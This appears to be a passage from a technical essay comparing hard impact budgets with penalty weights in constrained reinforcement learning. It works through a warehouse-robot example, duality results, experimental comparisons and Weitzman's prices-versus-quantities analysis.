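Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier methods for lexicographic tasks as heuristics without guarantees, some of which never reach the goal. These tasks are difficult because the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that follow, doesn't apply. With a limit of five broken items per shift, for example, a robot that has already broken four should act differently from one that has broken none,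 even in the same aisle. Tercan and Prabhu instead propose an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

A ranking works well for a few limits of clearly different importance, such as injuries, then broken stock, then untidiness. It works less well for objectives that should trade off smoothly, because the agent will give up any amount of a lower-ranked objective to reach the threshold on a higher-ranked one.

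### Giving each objective a KL limit

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, compare objectives by how far each may move the policy. Their method, MO-MPO, repeats these steps:

1. For each objective k, the agent learns a separate Q-function, Qₖ, for its current policy.
2. For each objective, it finds the action probabilities that improve Qₖ most while staying within εₖ nats of the current policy on average.
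3. It fits a single new policy to all of these distributions, with a further KL limit on the overall change.

The solution to the second step is

qₖ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp[Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ],

where π is the current policy and ηₖ is a temperature that the algorithm calculates from εₖ. If someone multiplies an objective's rewards by 20, its Q-values and its temperature both become 20 times larger, and the probabilities stay the same.

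Suppose a robot turns left or right with equal probability, and turning left is faster but turning right uses less energy. A limit of 0.01 nats on the speed objective allows it to raise the probability of turning left to about 57%. A limit of 0.002 nats on the energy objective allows it to lower that probability to about 47%. The policy that best fits both distributions is their average, so the robot turns left 52% of the time after this update. The result is the same whether the designer measures energy in joules or kilowatt-hours.

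Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested this with three actions and two objectives. They compared MO-MPO with a version that used ordinary weights, and both gave sensible results at first. When they multiplied the rewards for one objective by 20, MO-MPO's choices did not change, but the weighted agent switched to the best action for that objective, even when the weights were meant to favour the other one.

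In Deep Sea Treasure, a gridworld in which more valuable treasures take longer to reach, ten policies offer the best possible trade-offs between value and time. MO-MPO found all ten and the weighted method found eight. But Abdolmaleki and colleagues tried 303 settings for MO-MPO and 101 for the weighted method, and they expected that better-chosen weights would have found all ten too. The treasure reached with MO-MPO depended mainly on the ratio of the two KL limits. Similar ratios led to similar treasures whether the limit for time was 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05.

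The advantage was larger for a simulated humanoid that had to run fast without using much energy. Each method's score was its hypervolume, which is larger when the policies the method finds cover a better range of trade-offs.

| Energy penalty | Weighted method | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 million | 5.9 million |
| Multiplied by 10 | 26 million | 69 million |

The two rows can't be compared with each other because the penalty is part of the score. With the larger penalty, the weighted agents no longer ran well, but the MO-MPO agents did. The methods performed about equally when a robot hand had to touch, lift and turn a peg, a task whose objectives didn't conflict. On a motion-capture task with five mostly aligned objectives, the weighted method had the higher hypervolume.

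They also trained a real robot arm to insert a peg into a hole without pressing too hard, with limits of 0.1 nats for the task and 0.05 for force. This version improved at both objectives from the start, whereas two weighted versions concentrated on one early in training. They trained each setting only once.

These KL limits work in the opposite direction from a safety cap. A larger ε gives an objective more influence, and ε = 0 makes the agent ignore it. A designer who set a very small ε for accidents, meaning to be strict, would produce a robot that did little to avoid them. The limits also apply to each update, measured from the current policy, so after thousands of updates the robot's policy can be far from the one it started with. No value of ε guarantees a particular accident rate.

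The automatic scaling also has a drawback for safety objectives. If all the available actions are almost equally safe, the algorithm magnifies the tiny differences between their Q-values until they use up the allowance, even if those differences are only learning errors. The warehouse team could use MO-MPO to balance speed, energy use and tidiness, but it should keep the caps on impact, divergence and accidents.

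### Several limits in language-model training

Separate limits can interfere with each other during training even when the designer never set an exchange rate between them. Girgis and colleagues found that this happens in GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

If the trainer adds the penalties to the reward before doing this calculation, each signal's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its multiplier. A violation that occurs in 1% of responses has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A task reward with a standard deviation of 0.5 therefore has five times as much influence as the violation when their multipliers are equal. Changing one multiplier also changes the shared standard deviation, which changes the strength of every other signal.

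One solution is to standardize the reward and each cost separately before combining them. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a similar method for language models, with a separate signal for each objective.

In a gridworld with 1% limits on stepping in lava and running low on battery, combining the signals before standardizing them drove both violation rates almost to zero. Standardizing them separately let the rates rise towards 1%, so the agent used its allowance. In another test, language models had to solve school mathematics problems in as few words as possible, with limits on wrong answers and badly formatted ones. With separate standardization, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 88.7% correctly, compared with 73.1% without it, but its answers were about twice as long.

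The driving experiment also shows why a trainer shouldn't set the reward to zero whenever the model breaks any limit. That method scored 0.612 on the benchmark's combined measure for real scenes, below the 0.651 the model had scored before reinforcement learning. One violation removed the credit for everything the model had done well, so the model had little to learn from. With separate limits and separate standardization, the score was 0.774.

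Even the best version missed its 99% targets on the difficult test scenes. It avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7% of the real scenes, stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% and drove in the correct direction in 98.9%. On the synthetic scenes, all three figures were below 90%. A team that trains an agent with several limits therefore has to check again that the agent meets each one under the conditions where it will be used.

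## Whether a budget only relocates the tuning of penalty weights

Separate limits spare the warehouse team from deciding how many nats equal one accident. But many training programs enforce each limit through a multiplier, and that multiplier is a penalty weight. A sceptic can therefore argue that budgets only move the choice of λ somewhere less visible:

1. Every binding budget has a shadow price, the extra task reward per unit that a slightly looser budget would bring.
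2. An agent that pays this price for each unit of impact behaves the same as an agent under the budget.
3. Choosing b is therefore choosing λ, and it is just as hard.

The argument is nearly right for limits on averages, but it can fail badly for hard limits on single plans.

### How a price can replace a limit

Suppose the limit applies to expected impact. For each policy, let U be its expected task utility and I its expected impact. The Lagrangian combines these with the limit:

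L = U − λ(I − b).

For a fixed λ, the λb term is the same for every policy, so a penalized agent would choose the policy with the highest L.

Now let V(b) be the highest expected utility available within a budget of b. If each extra unit of budget brings no more utility than the one before, a straight line can touch the graph of V at b and lie on or above it everywhere else. If that line has slope λ, then for any other budget b′

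V(b′) ≤ V(b) + λ(b′ − b), which rearranges to V(b′) − λb′ ≤ V(b) − λb.

Therefore, no policy scores higher under a penalty of λ than the best policy for budget b. The slope λ is the budget's shadow price.

This reasoning holds only if V has diminishing returns. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that it does in a constrained Markov decision process with bounded rewards, as long as some policy meets every limit with room to spare. For any two policies, there is a third that takes each action in each state as often as an even mixture of the two would. Its reward and costs are the averages of theirs, so V halfway between two budgets is at least the average of V at those budgets. With the right λ, the highest value of L then equals the best utility under the limit, which is what "zero duality gap" means.

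A neural network can't represent every policy exactly, but Paternain and colleagues showed that the resulting duality gap can be made arbitrarily small by using a more flexible network. Small errors matter more over long horizons. If a network can match any policy to within 0.001 in each state, its state and action frequencies can still be off by up to 0.1 in total at γ = 0.99.

The same equivalence appears in *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which scores how well language models decide whether to answer a question or decline it. When a model declines an answerable question, the user may turn to customer support, which has limited capacity. *UtilityBench* proves that capping the total number of these refusals is equivalent to setting a fixed penalty for each one, and that a model can meet the cap exactly by randomizing when answering and declining tie. It sets the penalty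 at 2 instead of choosing a cap. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, a model should answer an answerable question when it is at least 73% sure. With no penalty for refusing, it would need to be 91% sure.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, set a budget and calculate the penalty weight from it. Their system samples between 1 and 16 responses to each mathematics question and takes a majority vote, subject to a limit on the average number of samples. A higher penalty per sample never raises the average, so a binary search can find the penalty that matches the limit. The match is approximate because the average changes in steps. In one test, a budget of 2.0 samples led to an average of 1.95.

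Zhai and colleagues call the solution exact, which seems too strong when every question must get one of a few fixed numbers of samples. But across 200 questions, at most one would need a fractional allocation, so the duality gap can't exceed 0.005 in accuracy. The gap can be much larger for a single decision.

### Hard limits that no weight can match

Under a hard budget, the warehouse robot picks one plan that must stay within the limit. At b = 2, it sorts the shelf. Loosening the limit slightly gains nothing, so the shadow price is zero, and a robot with a penalty weight of zero would rebuild the warehouse. Raising b by a whole unit, to 3, gains 0.1 because the robot can then rearrange the aisle. But with λ = 0.1 it would still rebuild the warehouse, for a net score of 0.5 against 0.4 for sorting the shelf. Weights between 0.125 and 0.5 make the robot sort the shelf, but the team can't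 derive them from the shadow price.

At b = 3, the robot rearranges the aisle, but no penalty weight makes it choose that plan. At λ = 0.125, where the robot switches from sorting one shelf to rebuilding, those two plans each net 0.375 and rearranging the aisle nets only 0.225. The Lagrangian's maximum can fall no lower than 0.75, but the best permitted plan is worth 0.6, so the duality gap is 0.15.

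If the budget of 3 applies to *expected* impact, budget and weight are equivalent again. The robot can flip a coin between sorting the shelf and rebuilding the warehouse, for an expected impact of 3 and an expected utility of 0.75, but it then has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. A designer who wants to rule out catastrophes needs to limit the impact of every plan, and the sceptic's argument fails for that kind of budget.

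TurnTrout proved that if some penalty weight selects a plan, some hard limit selects it too, but the reverse isn't true. A hard limit can select any plan unless another plan has more utility and no more impact. For a penalty weight to select a plan, no other plan can have more utility after subtracting its weighted impact. If a separate limit excluded rebuilding, any λ below 0.05 would make the robot rearrange the aisle.

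Weights can also fail to single out the right policy when the limits apply to averages and the duality gap is zero. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that monitors two areas. From a central point it can go to either area, and from an area it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each area and otherwise as much time as possible at the centre. The agent solves this by choosing at random between the two available moves at every step, so it spends a third of its time in each place.

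Suppose the agent instead earns 1 per step at the centre, λ₁ in area A and λ₂ in area B. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time at the centre, which leaves too little for the two areas. If either weight is above 1, it stays forever in the area with the larger weight. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the weights don't determine which one the agent follows.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by letting the weights change while the agent works. The weight for an area rises when the agent has spent too little time there, and the agent learns in training how to act under any combination of weights. They proved that the agent's long-run averages meet every minimum and that its reward is close to the best possible. All 100 runs met the requirements in a test with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. The budget here corresponds to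 a rule for changing λ rather than a single value. The method suits patrols, where the agent can make up a shortfall later, but a robot that has rebuilt a warehouse can't offset that change by sorting shelves on the next shift.

Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) presents a method for agents that must meet their limits under the worst case in a range of possible environments. It gives an example where a transition probability could lie anywhere between two values, and the duality gap is positive unless those values are equal.

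### What the designer has to know

Even where a budget and a weight are equivalent, the budget may be easier to choose. Paternain and colleagues point out that the relationship between limits and weights isn't simple, and that stating limits is often considerably easier. The right λ is the slope of V, which depends on the environment, the task reward and everything else the agent could do. An insurer who knows none of this can set a limit of ten dock accidents per 10,000 shifts. If the team changes the warehouse layout, the limit stays the same and the training program finds a new multiplier.

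A limit also doesn't need to change when the task reward is rescaled, as the earlier arithmetic with the four plans showed. An outside inspector can check it by counting the accidents in a log and comparing the total with ten. To check that a robot acted on λ = 0.2, the inspector would need the reward function, the impact measure and a list of the plans the robot turned down.

A penalty weight has the advantage of letting the agent have more impact when the task is worth more. If the shelves hold urgent medical supplies, people may accept an impact of 3, but a budget of 2 still forbids it. The same flexibility is dangerous when a catastrophic plan is available. At λ = 0.2, the warehouse robot switches from sorting to rebuilding once every plan's task utility is 1.6 times as high.

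The argument that a budget only relocates the tuning is strongest for attainable-utility impact. Insurers have no figure for how much impact, measured in paperclips, is acceptable, so the designer will probably raise b from a low value and watch what the agent does, which is also how they would search for 1/λ. The budget does remove the dependence on the reward's scale, but the designer must still do most of the search.

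### Fixed weights against limits in experiments

Several teams have compared the two approaches directly. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded simulated robots for running in a wide circle but required them to stay within a narrower safe area. Their algorithm, CPO, calculates a new multiplier at every update so that the next policy should roughly meet the limit. They also tried fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50.

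For Ant, a four-legged robot, an agent trained with a penalty weight of 1 maximized reward but incurred huge costs, while one trained with a weight of 5 avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. CPO brought the cost close to the limit. A weight of 2 or 3 might have worked as well, but the researchers didn't test either.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, set a minimum instead of a maximum. A simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, had to reach a target speed on rough ground while using little power. When they rewarded speed without a cap and penalised power with a fixed weight of 0.003, the robot stood still. Lowering the weight to 0.001 made it run the whole course at about 1.25 metres per second. They found it hard to get any moderate speed this way.

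They then trained agents to follow targets between 0 and 0.5 metres per second. The table shows how far each agent's average speed was from the target, in metres per second, and its power penalty in watts.

| Target speed | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.0003 | Minimum-speed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00, 159 W | +0.21, 324 W | 0.00, 142 W |
| 0.3 | −0.02, 315 W | +0.16, 336 W | +0.02, 188 W |
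| 0.5 | −0.10, 366 W | +0.01, 594 W | +0.05, 361 W |
| 0.6 (not in training) | −0.20, 686 W | −0.07, 771 W | −0.04, 774 W |

With a penalty weight of 0.001, the robot did well on slow targets but fell short of a target speed of 0.5. With a weight of 0.0003, it nearly matched 0.5 but went three times too fast when the target was 0.1. The constrained agent stayed within 0.05 of every target in the training range, but at 0.6, outside that range, it also fell short of its required minimum speed. A limit therefore means the same thing in a new situation, but the agent may not meet it.

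In a third comparison, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the same limit to six different robots. They capped average motor torque at 25% to make the motors last longer, and compared this with fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. A weight of 0.1 left two robots over the cap, at 28.5% and 32.8%, while a third used little torque but earned a reward of about zero. With the cap, torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, and three of the robots were slightly over.

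The cap did much worse on a robot called Walker2d. With no penalty, it used 24.6% torque and earned a reward of 3,364. Under the cap, it used 25.2% and earned 592. The limit was hardly binding, if at all, but the method that enforced it reduced the robot's reward by over 80%.

The limits in these comparisons applied mostly to averages, so by duality, a penalty weight that does about as well as the limit should usually exist. The experiments therefore show only that people have trouble finding that weight and that it changes from task to task. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the positive weights that Tessler and colleagues tried were at least a factor of 1,000 apart.

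### The tuning that remains inside the algorithm

A program that enforces a budget by adjusting λ has its own settings, including the starting value of λ and the size of each adjustment. Achiam and colleagues found that a starting value of 1,000 kept simple robots within their limit but could greatly reduce their reward. With a starting value of zero, the Ant robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update. The budgeted quantity then rose faster than λ could adjust.

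Newer studies report the same problem. In the *CSPO* (2026) tests, the standard method PPO-Lagrangian often became too cautious when its multiplier started high, while a low starting value could lead to long periods of constraint violation. The paper's own algorithm recovered more reliably from bad starting values but was still somewhat sensitive to them. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and adjusts the multiplier with a controller that estimates disturbances. This reduced the oscillation in simulation.

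Part of the instability is mathematical. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the exact multiplier is zero when the average cost is just under the limit and jumps to its highest permitted value when the cost is just over. With a limit of 25 and a ceiling of 100, a rise in cost from 24.9 to 25.1 would move the multiplier from 0 to 100. The paper adds a term that makes the change gradual. Ordinary methods avoid the jump by moving the multiplier in small steps, but this makes them slow to react.

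*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* provides the clearest support for the sceptic. Its agents have budgets, but the multiplier that enforces them needs a ceiling and a step size in each environment. The researchers took both from the sweep of fixed weights described earlier, so they had to test penalty weights before they could use the budget.

The ceiling doesn't have to be precise, however. In the method they used for training, the multiplier peaked on average at 25% to 46% of its ceiling, so a somewhat higher or lower ceiling might have worked about as well. Mistakes are also easier to notice with a budget. If a setting inside the algorithm is wrong, the team can often see in the logs that the agent is over its limit or far below it, whereas a fixed weight comes with no stated target to compare the logs with.

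### Prices against quantities

Economists face the same choice with pollution, which a government can tax or cap. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman begins by agreeing with the sceptic that a regulator with full knowledge can get the same result from either instrument, and needs the same information to set either one correctly. The exception he notes is that, without the usual convexity assumptions, some levels of output may have no price that supports them. The plan to rearrange the aisle is an example of this exception.

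A price and a quota have different effects when the regulator is unsure of the producer's costs. If costs turn out to be high, a producer facing a price will make less, while one with a quota will make the same amount as before. Weitzman calculated the expected advantage of prices over quantities as

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″).

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, C″ is how quickly marginal cost rises with output, and B″ is how quickly marginal benefit changes with output. B″ is negative because each extra unit brings less benefit than the last. Prices are better if marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls, and quantities are better if it rises more slowly.

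Weitzman wrote about producers, so applying the formula to AI agents is an inference. Here the product is restraint, its benefit is the harm avoided, and its cost is the task value given up.

Suppose x units of impact add 22x − x²/2 to task value on busy days and 18x − x²/2 on quiet days, and do hx²/2 of harm on either. Busy and quiet days are equally common. The robot observes which kind of day it is, but the team must set a limit or a weight in advance. Then C″ = 1, B″ = −h and σ² = 4, so Δ = 2(1 − h). The formula is exact in both cases below because the limit binds every day and the weight never stops the robot completely.

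| How fast marginal harm rises (h) | Best limit | Best weight | Impact under the weight | Average net value, limit | Average net value, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 14 or 18 | 160 | 161.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 or 6 | 40 | 34 |

The weight is slightly better when harm rises gently, because the robot does more on busy days, but the limit is clearly better when harm rises steeply. In the steep case, the robot causes 72 units of harm on busy days and 8 on quiet ones under the weight, compared with 32 every day under the limit.

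Weitzman observed that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities, because Δ, the advantage of prices over quantities, falls without limit as the benefit curve bends more sharply. Harm with a threshold is an extreme case of such a bend. If racking holds up to a certain load and then collapses, a small error in the penalty weight could lead the robot to overload it, so the team should use a limit.

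The formula also assumes that the producer knows its real costs, which fails for a robot with a faulty reward function. Suppose the difference between busy and quiet days is only noise in the reward, and the true task value is always 20x − x²/2. With h = 0.25, the average net value under the weight falls from 161.5 to 157.5, while under the limit it stays at 160. In this example, the weight does better than the limit only if more than 62.5% of the variance in measured task value reflects real differences in task value. Designers use impact limits because they distrust the reward function, which is a reason to prefer a limit even when harm rises gently.

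Prices do better when many producers have independent costs, because a single price lets those with low costs produce more. A fleet of robots with different jobs might benefit in the same way. But copies of one model are likely to share their errors, and when costs are perfectly correlated, Weitzman's result for many producers is the same as for one.

### Hobson and TurnTrout on hard limits

Donald Hobson and TurnTrout disagreed about whether to use a constraint or a penalty for low-impact agents. Hobson's worry about plans with astronomical impact favored a constraint. With utility capped at 1, as in TurnTrout's reply, a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ could beat doing nothing only if the penalty weight λ were below 10⁻⁵⁰. TurnTrout also thought a penalty would be safe given a large enough buffer between useful plans and catastrophes, and said there were good theoretical reasons not to use constraints,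 but didn't list them in the comment.

The post itself suggests that an agent under a hard limit will use up its allowance for very little gain. Suppose mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour's work and a newspaper route pays $45 for four hours. Someone with a limit of four hours takes the newspaper route, even though the three extra hours earn only $8.33 each. Someone who values their time at $10 an hour mows the lawn instead. Similarly, the warehouse robot at b = 3 rearranges an aisle instead of sorting a shelf, causing two more units of impact for 0.1 more utility.

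The post also favours penalties because they tend to put catastrophes further along the scale. In the warehouse, rebuilding becomes the best plan at 1/λ = 8 under a penalty, compared with b = 5 under a budget. But the threshold for the useful plan also rises, from b = 1 to 1/λ = 2, so the ratio between the two thresholds falls from 5 to 4.

Hobson's worry seems more serious, because it concerns what happens if the bound on utility fails, whereas an agent that wastes its allowance still stays within budget. The team can also use both a budget and a penalty. With a hard budget of 3 and any λ between 0.05 and 0.5, the robot sorts the shelf. If λ is too low, it rearranges an aisle for little benefit, and if λ is too high, it stays idle. It doesn't rebuild the warehouse in either case.
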